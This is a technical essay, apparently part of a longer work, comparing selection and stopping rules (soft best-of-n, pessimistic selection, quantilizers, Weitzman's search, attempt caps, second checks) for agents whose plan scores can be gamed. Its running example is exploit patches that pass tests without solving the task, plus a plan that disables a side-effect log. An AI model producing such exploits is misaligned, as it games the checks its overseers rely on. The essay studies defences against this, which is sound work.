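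- sets a target for each action, as close to its current target as that action's range allows;
- picks one action whose target is no higher than its current target and another whose target is no lower;
- chooses between the two with probabilities that make the average equal its current target;
- observes the result and carries the target over to the new situation, at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals now possible.

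If the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable, the expected total equals the target. The proof covers finite problems in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

SatisfIA's example is an agent shopping for apples, which come in packs of three. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which arrives too late a third of the time. At the market, it can buy one pack or two. Suppose it aspires to three apples on average. It could walk and buy one pack, which always yields three. It could also take public transport and, if it arrives in time, buy one or two packs with equal probability. This yields zero, three or six apples, each a third of the time. Both plans meet the aspiration, so the agent can use a further criterion, such as low variability, to choose between them.

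The guarantee covers only the average. SatisfIA warns that an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate could meet a target for average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The further criteria have to exclude such plans. These criteria include how much the agent changes its environment, how novel its behaviour is, and how much capacity it has to alter the world drastically.

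Criteria like these can also put a system outside the scope of the retargetability theorem, because they use information other than utility. Suppose the satisficer in the Pac-Man table always took the left-hand outcome if it was worth at least 3, because some criterion rated it safest. It would go left under four of the six assignments, and the tendency towards the larger set would disappear. That rating would make no sense in Pac-Man, but it would be reasonable if going left meant letting people switch the system off.

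One objection is that maximization isn't the main problem, because an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still come into conflict with people who might stop it. Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a serious problem and thinks a system should refuse such tasks, so aspirations are only one part of a safe design.

The approach is also hard to apply to current systems. SatisfIA calls for developers to write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model, which excludes an agent built as a single large neural network. Most coding agents today use one network both to predict what actions will do and to choose among them.

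The safety criteria can also be wrong, as the measure of side effects was when a plan switched off the log, and then the weights matter again. Suppose a safety check rejects 90% of the exploit variants and no honest plans. Under base weights, the check cuts the exploit share from 1% to 0.1%. Under equal weights for each distinct plan, it cuts the share only from 99% to 91%, because 30 variants remain alongside three honest plans.

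Searching for the safest plan can be worse than drawing at random from the plans that pass the check. Suppose each exploit variant independently has a 1% chance of being rated safer than every honest plan. A system that rates all 303 passing plans and returns the best-rated one returns an exploit 95% of the time. If it rates only ten passing plans drawn from the base distribution, it returns an exploit about 0.1% of the time.

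## Selection rules that discount the highest scores

Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring option, while a quantilizer ignores score differences within its top fraction. Other rules still favour high scores but limit how much an extreme one counts. Suppose a system has drawn five patches, A to E, with scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.95 out of 1. The first four are legitimate and E is an exploit, but the system can detect only that E's score is far above the others, so best-of-5 always returns E.

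### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the automatic win for the top candidate with a weighted random choice. The system draws n candidates and returns candidate i with probability

e^(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/T),

where rᵢ is its score and T is a setting called the temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n. If T is very high, all n candidates are about equally likely, which amounts to a single draw from the base distribution. With the five patches, the rule returns E 61% of the time at T = 0.2 and 27% of the time at T = 1.

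As the number of candidates n grows, the output approaches a "tilted" distribution, which multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(r/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. No other distribution has a higher average score for the same KL divergence from the base distribution. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the rule's actual output is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. This bound is about 0.1 nats with 366 candidates at T = 0.2, but reaching the same bound at T = 0.1 takes about 55,000. A high average score does not ensure good plans if the scores are wrong.

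### Best-of-Poisson and the turning point

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and T. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It picks a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, draws k + 1 candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of a tilted distribution with the same average score rank, so it nearly achieves the ideal trade-off with only μ + 1 draws on average.

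Both rules leave open how strongly to favor high scores. The best choice depends on the calibration curve, Q(u), which plots true value against score rank. If this curve has a single peak, best-of-n's average true value, V(n), also has at most one peak. A single-peaked curve crosses any given level at most twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. Averaging the curve with best-of-n's weights can't add crossings, so V(n) also crosses each level at most twice. If V(n) rose, fell and rose again, it would cross some level three times. The same argument applies to Best-of-Poisson.

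Khalaf and colleagues' stronger theorem, that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true value, is too broad. Suppose plans have true value 1 between the 30th and 80th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. V(n) is then 0.51 with one candidate, 0.57 with two, 0.18 with 15 and 0.63 with 100, so it has two turning points.

Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the turning point from a sample of plans with known scores and true values. It converts the scores to quantiles and then, for best-of-n, solves

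∫ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

which is the condition for V(n) to have zero slope. In the running example, this recovers the peak at 38 candidates. With the two-peaked curve, HedgeTune could settle on two candidates and miss the better results at 100.

HedgeTune needs true values only once, and they can come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use. But detecting rare exploits requires a large sample. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 plans contains no exploit 37% of the time, and the sample would then give no reason to stop adding candidates. A sample of 5,000 reduces that chance to 0.7%.

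To test their rules, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and corrupted the highest scores, so that better summaries near the top scored lower. With the top 5% corrupted, soft best-of-n at its best temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% when there were around 50 or more candidates. Both rules used the same n, and choosing a smaller n for best-of-n would also have avoided some of the loss.

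They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores served as the true values. Where the true value under best-of-n rose and then fell as more candidates were drawn, tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat. Tuning therefore didn't improve the best result, but drawing too many candidates did little harm. In some other runs, true value fell or stagnated at first and improved only with many candidates, so an early decline doesn't always mean a search should stop.

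### Why coverage matters

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how much any selection rule can achieve with an imperfect score. Let ε² be the score's average squared error over the base distribution. Best-of-n makes no plan more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the score's average squared error on the plans it returns is at most nε², and its average error on them is at most √n · ε. These limits grow with n because selection can concentrate on the plans that the score gets wrong.

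Drawing too few candidates is also a problem, because the pool may not contain a good plan. The number needed depends on coverage, which is how likely the base distribution is to propose the plans an ideal rule would return. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a number C, where a lower C means better coverage. To calculate C, they divide the probability that the ideal rule returns a plan by the probability that the base distribution proposes it, then average this ratio over the plans the ideal rule returns. If 1% of proposals are correct and the ideal rule picks among them at random, C is 100.

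With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal rule by at most

C/n + √n · ε.

As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises. At the best n, their total is roughly (Cε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √(Cε²), and that in some cases no choice of n lets best-of-n reach that limit. If Cε² is 0.001, the best-of-n total is roughly 0.1 and the limit is about 0.03.

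### Pessimistic selection

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each plan the weight

w = max(0, (r − b)/β),

where r is its score, β sets the degree of caution and b is a baseline. The algorithm has two steps:

- It draws N candidates and chooses b so that their average weight is 1.
- It goes through N candidates and accepts each with probability w/M, where M is the weight of a plan with the highest possible score. It returns the first one it accepts, or one further random draw if it accepts none.

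The second step is first-acceptable search with a random acceptance test that high-scoring plans pass more often. If the five patches represent the whole base distribution and β is 0.2, the baseline is 0.45, patch D gets a weight of 1, and patch E gets a weight of 2.5.

| Patch | Score | Best-of-5 | Soft best-of-5 (T = 0.2) | Pessimistic (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0% | 6% | 5% |
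| B | 0.55 | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| C | 0.60 | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| D | 0.65 | 0% | 14% | 20% |
| E (exploit) | 0.95 | 100% | 61% | 50% |

Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from the settings. At T = 0.25, soft selection has about the same average score as the pessimistic rule and returns E 52% of the time.

The two rules differ much more when an exploit is rare and its score is extreme. Suppose one plan in a thousand is an exploit that scores 1 and all the others score 0. With many candidates and both settings at 0.2, soft best-of-n returns the exploit 13% of the time and the pessimistic rule returns it 0.6% of the time. At this setting, exponential weights can make a plan up to 148 times as likely to be returned, while pessimistic weights can make it at most 6 times as likely.

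The next table compares the rules on the running example. Each rule operates on score ranks, and its strength is set so that the average rank of the returned plan is 95%.

| Rule | Largest density ratio | Returns an honest plan | Returns an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 84.6% | 1.9% |
| Best-of-Poisson (μ = 18.9) | 19.9 | 84.5% | 2.0% |
| Soft best-of-n, many candidates | 20 | 84.5% | 2.0% |
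| Pessimistic selection | 13.3 | 87.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

When they put equal pressure on the score, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson are no safer here than best-of-n. They help when they reduce the total pressure, but whoever uses them has to know how far to reduce it. Pessimistic selection returns about 30% fewer exploits than best-of-19 but more than the quantilizer, which has the lowest possible density ratio for a given average rank.

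For a fixed β and a large enough N, the pessimistic rule falls short of the ideal by at most about √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β, a bound that doesn't grow with N. The shortfall can still grow with N if it starts below this bound, but it can't exceed the bound. Setting β to ε/√C gives the best guarantee any rule can have, up to a constant factor. C and ε are usually unknown, so designers have to tune β on examples with known true values.

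Using the small language model Phi-3-Mini, Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with the pessimistic rule at its best β, across four reward models and three sets of questions. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model, OASST, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.0%. Because the comparison tuned β but not n, it somewhat favours the pessimistic rule.

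Their theory offers a reason for the small differences. If every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal rule can pick any right answer at random, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal. Pessimism should matter more when true value comes in degrees, as it does for patches a maintainer would have to review.

### Letting the scores decide

Soft selection can be too trusting and pessimistic selection too timid, and the better choice may vary from task to task. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the highest scores on each task to choose a mixture of the two. Their rule scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and weights each candidate by

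(1 + (α − 1)r/T)^(1/(α−1)).

When α is close to 1, this rule is soft best-of-n. When α is 2, the weight rises linearly with the score, as in pessimistic selection. To set α, the rule takes the top K of N scores, with K about √N, and calculates κ, the average of ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)), where r is each of those K scores and s is the next score below them. κ is large if many scores are close to the maximum. The rule sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median κ across tasks.

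Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, although the term usually refers to scores with no upper limit and frequent extremes. They argue that selecting more aggressively gains little and risks exploiting errors when many plans already score close to the maximum, but that only aggressive selection will find high scores when they are rare. They support this by analysing an upper limit on the shortfall in the two extreme cases, but the formula for α between those extremes is a rule of thumb.

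The tests of Best-of-Tails used mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of best-of-n often rose and then fell, while pessimistic selection levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimistic selection and avoided the late decline. The results were similar when a second reward model supplied the true values.

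κ can be calculated without true values, although T and κ₀ still need validation. But the shape of the scores doesn't show whether the highest ones are correct, and in Gui and colleagues' experiments the spread of the highest scores didn't predict where best-of-n failed. With the five patches and κ₀ = 0.1, the top two scores give a κ of 1.1 and an α of 1.92. At T = 0.2, the rule then returns E only 28% of the time. In a larger pool, the same exploit can have much less effect on κ. Suppose 1,024 candidates include one exploit scored 0.95, and the next 32 scores are all 0.60. The exploit contributes only one of 32 terms, so κ is 0.065 and α is 1.39, which is closer to the trusting end. Hsu and colleagues also warn that κ is unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates.

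### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use how unusual a plan looks as a second kind of evidence. Block also co-wrote the work on pessimistic selection, which the three now consider too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones.

Their "caution" method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where agents seek out situations they can't yet predict. It takes the reward model's internal representation of each response and trains a small network to predict it, using ordinary responses from the language model. The network tends to predict familiar responses well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its squared error therefore serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, and the system returns the candidate with the highest value of

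score − λ × prediction error.

Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no true values, though choosing λ requires some. Suppose the prediction error is 0.1 for patches A to D and 0.8 for E, and λ is 0.5. E's adjusted score is 0.55 and D's is 0.60, so the system returns D. It would reject E even if E were an unusually good patch.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with answers from Llama 3.2 3B, scored by OASST, the same weak reward model as before. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates.

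| Questions | Score only | Familiarity only | Score and familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined rule also peaked higher than the score alone, at 82.6% against 79.3%, and then fell only 1.5 points by 512 candidates, compared with 7.7 points for the score alone. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. The gains there were large because OASST ranked these answers badly, and they would be smaller with a better reward model.

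A larger predictor matched the representations more accurately but gave worse selections, probably because it also predicted unfamiliar responses well. Predicting the output of a random network raised final accuracy on GSM8K to 74.9%, while predicting the reward model's own representation raised it to 81.0% at the same λ. Yu and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that the penalty improves on best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards.

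One of their examples suggests that the penalty can respond to an answer's format rather than its errors. A long, wrong answer to a word problem about laundry had the highest score of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer miscalculated how much laundry one person does, but it also ignored the required format for the final number. Yu and colleagues think the format probably made the answer look unfamiliar. An answer with the same mistake in the right format might have stayed near the top.

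### Adding thresholds on other criteria

A system can also limit the influence of one score by requiring acceptable results on others. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* presents SITAlign, which maximizes a primary score, such as helpfulness, while keeping secondary scores, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds.

SITAlign makes this choice one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes ten candidate next tokens, completes the response from each one and scores the completions on every criterion. It then picks a token at random, with probabilities that depend on all the scores. A criterion that already meets its threshold gets no weight, and one that falls short gets more. The method needs a reward model and a threshold for each criterion, and language models that can write plausible completions.

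With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign had a 22.3% higher rate of wins and ties for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, than a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. With a threshold on humour, the improvement was about 10%. The theory bounds how far the method falls short of the best policy according to the same reward models, so it doesn't cover errors in those models. The paper leaves open whether thresholds reduce overoptimization.

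SITAlign probably offers only partial protection. It still maximizes the primary score, so an exploit that meets the other thresholds keeps its advantage. Its thresholds also apply to expected scores, and a good average can include some very bad responses. Checking every finished plan would be stricter. In the running example, if a second check rejected nine in ten exploits and no honest plans, best-of-19 would return an exploit 0.2% of the time instead of 1.9%.

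### When exploits look ordinary

All these rules depend on some visible difference between exploits and honest plans. Suppose patch E, the exploit, scored 0.62 instead of 0.95 and looked as familiar as the others. Discounting the highest score would then make the result worse. Best-of-5 would return D, which is honest, but soft selection at T = 0.2 would return E 23% of the time, and pessimistic selection at β = 0.2 would return it 24% of the time.

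If exploits make up 1% of passing plans at every score and every level of familiarity, any passing plan a rule picks has a 1% chance of being an exploit. Over many tasks, the rules might differ in how often they return a passing plan, but the same share of those plans would be exploits. Excluding the very top scores, as some people suggest for quantilizers, wouldn't change that share either.

The limit that Huang and colleagues prove for all selection rules comes from the same difficulty. A rule that uses only scores and base probabilities can't distinguish two situations where these are the same but the true values differ. If C is 100 and ε² is 0.001, every such rule falls short of the ideal by at least 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one situation.

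False acceptances that look ordinary are probably common in software, as with the 25 Django patches that shared the same omission. A predictor trained on typical patches would see many like them, so it might penalize a rarer, correct patch. The caution method learns what is normal from the language model's own responses, so deliberate exploits can also look normal if the model often produces them.

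Selection can then improve only with new information about the plans. For the Django patches, one more test with a password that isn't already a string would be enough.

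## Deciding when to stop if a wrong acceptance is costly

If exploits look just like honest plans, no ranking will separate them. A system can still control how long it searches, what it accepts, and when it gives up and returns nothing. Economists have a well-developed theory of when to stop searching, but its standard version assumes the searcher can see what each option is really worth.

### Pandora's boxes

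In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines a searcher, Pandora, with several closed boxes that each contain a reward. She knows how likely each possible reward is, but she has to pay to open a box and see what it holds. When she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found.

The solution gives each box a reservation value, which is the guaranteed reward that Pandora would find exactly as attractive as opening the box. If opening a box takes no time and costs c, its reservation value z satisfies

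E[max(x − z, 0)] = c,

where x is the reward in the box and E stands for the average. Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value next. She should stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every box that is still closed.

In Weitzman's example, an organization could develop two technologies to cut its costs but would use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

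| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 20%, otherwise 0 |
| Value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation value | 55.8 | 58.0 |

Omega's reservation value z solves z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8z)/1.21. The organization pays 20 now, and two periods later it gets either 240 or the guaranteed fallback z.

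The organization should develop omega first, because a success would make alpha unnecessary, and develop alpha only if omega fails. This plan is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and less risky, and has a higher average payoff.

If every box holds either nothing or the same reward R, a box that succeeds with probability p has a reservation value of R − c/p. Pandora therefore opens boxes in descending order of their chance of success per unit of cost, which is the order derived in "How the order of the search decides the result".

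Rewards below a box's reservation value don't affect that value, because Pandora can always decline a bad reward. A wider spread among the highest possible rewards raises the reservation value. Weitzman concludes that options with a small chance of a large payoff are prime candidates for early investigation.

That advice can backfire if the searcher sees only a score. Suppose a team has two ways to generate a patch, and each try deducts 1 point. The first always produces a patch that scores 10 and is worth 10. The second produces a patch that scores 5 in nine tries out of ten, and otherwise an exploit that scores 30 but does serious damage. If the team treats scores as rewards, the reservation values are 9 for the first method and 20 for the second. The team therefore tries the second method first, and one time in ten it gets an exploit and stops there.

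### Fewer samples from language models

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each language model response as a box and its reward-model score as the reward. All the boxes are alike, so they share one reservation value, and Weitzman's rule becomes first-acceptable search with that value as the threshold.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1 − √(2c), where c is the cost of a draw. A cost of 0.005 gives a threshold of 0.9, so the system acts as a 0.1-quantilizer. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the system draws from the top 1%. If scores in the running example were spread this way, the exploit share would rise from 1% to 10%. Cheaper computing makes the rule select more strongly for high scores, whether or not the score is reliable enough to justify it.

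In practice, the distribution of scores is unknown and varies between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper half from the responses generated so far, and stop generating when the best score exceeds a deliberately high estimate of the threshold. They also convert each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response, treating a score at the 99th percentile as certain acceptance.

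The rule was tested on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. At target acceptance rates of 75% or more, it matched best-of-n with 15 to 35% fewer responses. The reduction was largest for the strictest targets.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule that assumes normally distributed scores and learns their mean and spread during the search. With this rule, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 6.5 responses per competition mathematics problem instead of 32, and its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.0%.

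Both methods maximize the reward-model score minus a penalty for sampling, so they save computation but don't guard against exploits. An exploit with an extreme score ends the search early. BEACON replaces unusually low scores before it updates its estimates, but keeps unusually high ones. This is reasonable for finding the highest score, but doesn't protect against that score being wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

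Choosing the option with the highest score makes that score misleading, even when there are no exploits and every score is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes.

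The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more often the best one. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option is the best 73% of the time, and its true value falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler originally understated the shortfall in such cases, giving 0.22 for this one, and corrected their figures in 2007.

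Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected value is

m + w(s − m), with w = V/(V + E),

where s is the score, m is the average true value, V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors.

For example, suppose plans are worth 50 on average, and true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 10. Then w is one half. The highest of ten scores averages 71.8, but the plan with that score is worth only 60.9 on average, which matches the formula.

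The correction leaves the ranking unchanged when every score has the same error variance, but it can reverse the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. For example, if a test with an error of 5 gives one patch 70 and a judge with an error of 20 gives another patch 80, the correction lowers those scores to 66 and 56.

The correction also affects when to stop. *Attraction versus Persuasion* (2018) studies a version of Pandora's problem in which opening a box reveals only a signal of its quality, so the searcher must rely on the expected value given that signal. In the example with an average of 50, suppose each draw deducts 0.12 points from the result. A system that treats scores as exact should continue until it finds a score of at least 78, which takes 44 draws on average. A system that uses corrected values should stop once a score reaches 74.5, which takes 24 draws on average.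 The second system searches less because part of any further increase in the score would be luck.

All this depends on knowing the distribution of the errors. If their standard deviation is 20 rather than the assumed 10, a plan that scores 80 is worth 56 on average, but the correction gives 65. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that some bias also remains if the assumed distribution of true values is wrong.

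Exploits cause a much larger error. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a worthless exploit that scores 100, while all the other plans behave as before. The formula gives a plan that scores 100 a value of 75. But the other plans score 100 so rarely that 95% of the plans with that score are exploits, if scores are rounded to whole numbers. The average value of a plan that scores 100 is therefore about 4.

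### When a pass is worth accepting

Suppose a good plan is worth 1, a bad plan costs C, and returning nothing is worth 0. If a fraction x of passing plans are bad, accepting one is worth

(1 − x) − Cx

on average. This is positive only if x < 1/(1 + C). If a bad plan does as much harm as a good plan does good, the system can tolerate bad plans up to half the time. If it does eight times as much harm, the limit is 11%, and at 99 times it is 1%. The running example, with an exploit share of 1%, is exactly at that last limit.

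*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for answering questions. A model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and a wrong answer would lose it t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and the model should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. Most of the popular benchmarks the paper examines, including SWE-bench, give no credit for declining to answer and no penalty for a wrong answer. This effectively sets C to zero, so submitting a doubtful patch never scores worse than submitting nothing.

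The fraction x should be the chance that this particular plan is bad, given all the information available to the system, including how many attempts failed before the plan passed.

### Why late passes call for an attempt cap

In Weitzman's model, opening one box gives no information about the others. But a system that samples repeatedly learns from its failures that a task is probably hard, as with the mix of tasks in "Stopping at the first acceptable plan". Half of those tasks are like the running example. On the other half, which are hard, honest passes and exploits each make up 0.1% of draws. The next table applies the acceptance rule to this mix, with C = 8 and no charge for computing.

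| Attempt cap | Exploit share among passes on the last attempt | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 0.26 |
| 25 | 10.5% | 0.34 |
| 50 | 38% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 50% | −1.06 |

The best cap is 25 attempts. A pass on the 26th attempt has an 11.3% chance of being an exploit, just over the limit of 11.1%, and the chance keeps rising after that. The best cap is 45 attempts if C is 2, and 14 if C is 20. If C is above 50, even the first attempt isn't worth making. No cap is needed if C is at most 1, because even on hard tasks only half of the passes are exploits.

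Setting the cap by the overall exploit share would be a mistake, because the many good plans from early attempts keep that share low even when later attempts lose value. With a cap of 100, exploits make up 8.5% of all the plans returned, which is below the limit, but the payoff is less than half of what a cap of 25 achieves.

Designers who don't know these rates can estimate the cap from a pilot. They can record the attempt on which each plan passed, review the plans carefully, and find the attempt at which the share of bad plans crosses 1/(1 + C). The small optimal caps that Stroebl and colleagues measured on programming tasks came from a similar calculation.

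An agent that revises its plan after each failure may need a much lower cap on attempts. In the example from "Retrying after seeing the test's verdict", where the exploit rate doubles after each failure, exploits make up 7.5% of passes on the fourth attempt and 13.9% on the fifth. With C = 8, the agent should ask for human help after four failed attempts, or clear its history and start again.

A system that knew which tasks were hard could skip them and search the easy ones without a limit, for an average payoff of 0.455. A single cap of 25 achieves about three-quarters of that without any advance information about the tasks.

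A budget shared among many tasks is another reason to give up on some of them. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that attempt k + 1 is the first success is p(1 − p)^k. This chance is highest for tasks of intermediate difficulty. After ten attempts, one more adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of success if p is 10%, but only about 0.1 if p is 0.1%. Yet *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found that in at least 13 of 221 papers on dividing computation among tasks, the hardest tasks get the most attempts.

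Bae simulated the alternative using stored samples. Using a related model's past results to choose which unsolved problem to try next raised the share solved from 14% to 27% on the hardest set of problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without such information, no policy did better than taking the unsolved problems in turn.

The gain almost disappeared when the test accepted 5% of wrong answers, because at that rate most passing answers to very hard problems are wrong. Moving attempts between tasks works better when false acceptances are rare. Using the public tests of CodeContests, Iyengar stopped each task once an answer passed and gave the remaining attempts to tasks with no passing answer. This raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points.

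### What a second check buys

A cap avoids bad plans by giving up on the tasks that produce most of them, but a second check can make those tasks worth attempting. Suppose the check passes 90% of honest plans and 10% of exploits, regardless of their score on the first test. On the hard tasks above, it would reduce the share of exploits among accepted plans from 50% to 10%, just under the limit for C = 8.

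If the system requires a plan to pass both checks, it no longer needs a cap except to save computation, and its average payoff rises from 0.34 to 0.54. This takes a lot of computation, since a hard task now needs 1,000 draws on average before a plan passes both.

Exploits score highest in the running example, so a stricter threshold on the first test that rejected as many honest plans as a second check would instead raise the exploit share on hard tasks to 53%. Changing the threshold only moves along the test's ROC curve, whereas a second check can improve on the whole curve because it adds new information. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows how a test's ROC curve and the model's chance of proposing good answers determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

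How much a second check helps depends on how often it rejects bad plans that have already passed the first test. If it misses many of the same flaws and passes 60% of those plans, then on hard tasks the share of accepted plans that are bad falls only to 40%. Xiong and colleagues' measure of side effects, described in "How the order of the search decides the result", acted as a second check on patches that had already passed their tests. Of the patches that passed both, 62% were still wrong, so accepting them would be worthwhile only if the harm from a bad patch were less than about 60% of the benefit from a good one.

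Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than one might expect, because a majority vote amplifies their tendency, whether it is right or wrong. If a judge accepts a wrong answer 70% of the time, a majority of nine accepts it 90% of the time. In Iyengar's data, on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, using nine judge calls instead of one lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct. On GPQA, it raised that share on 86% of the questions, and the average rose from 56.9% to 63.8%.

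Even a good second check can do harm if the system can't try again. The check above rejects one honest plan in ten. With C = 8, using it on a plan that has already passed helps only if the plan's chance of being an exploit is between 1.4% and 53%. If the chance is lower, it is better to accept the plan without the check, and if it is higher, it is better to return nothing.

A second check also helps against the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of ten plans had an average score of 71.8 and an average true value of 60.9. A new score with an independent, unbiased error would average 60.9, because the new score played no part in choosing the plan.

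This advantage is lost if the system keeps searching until a plan also does well on the second check, because it is then selecting on both scores. If the agent sees the second check's result and revises its plan, it can also learn to satisfy both checks without solving the task. It is safest to keep the second check out of the search and use it once, on the plan the system is about to return. Since it examines only one plan per task, it can be something much more expensive than the first test, such as a review by a person.
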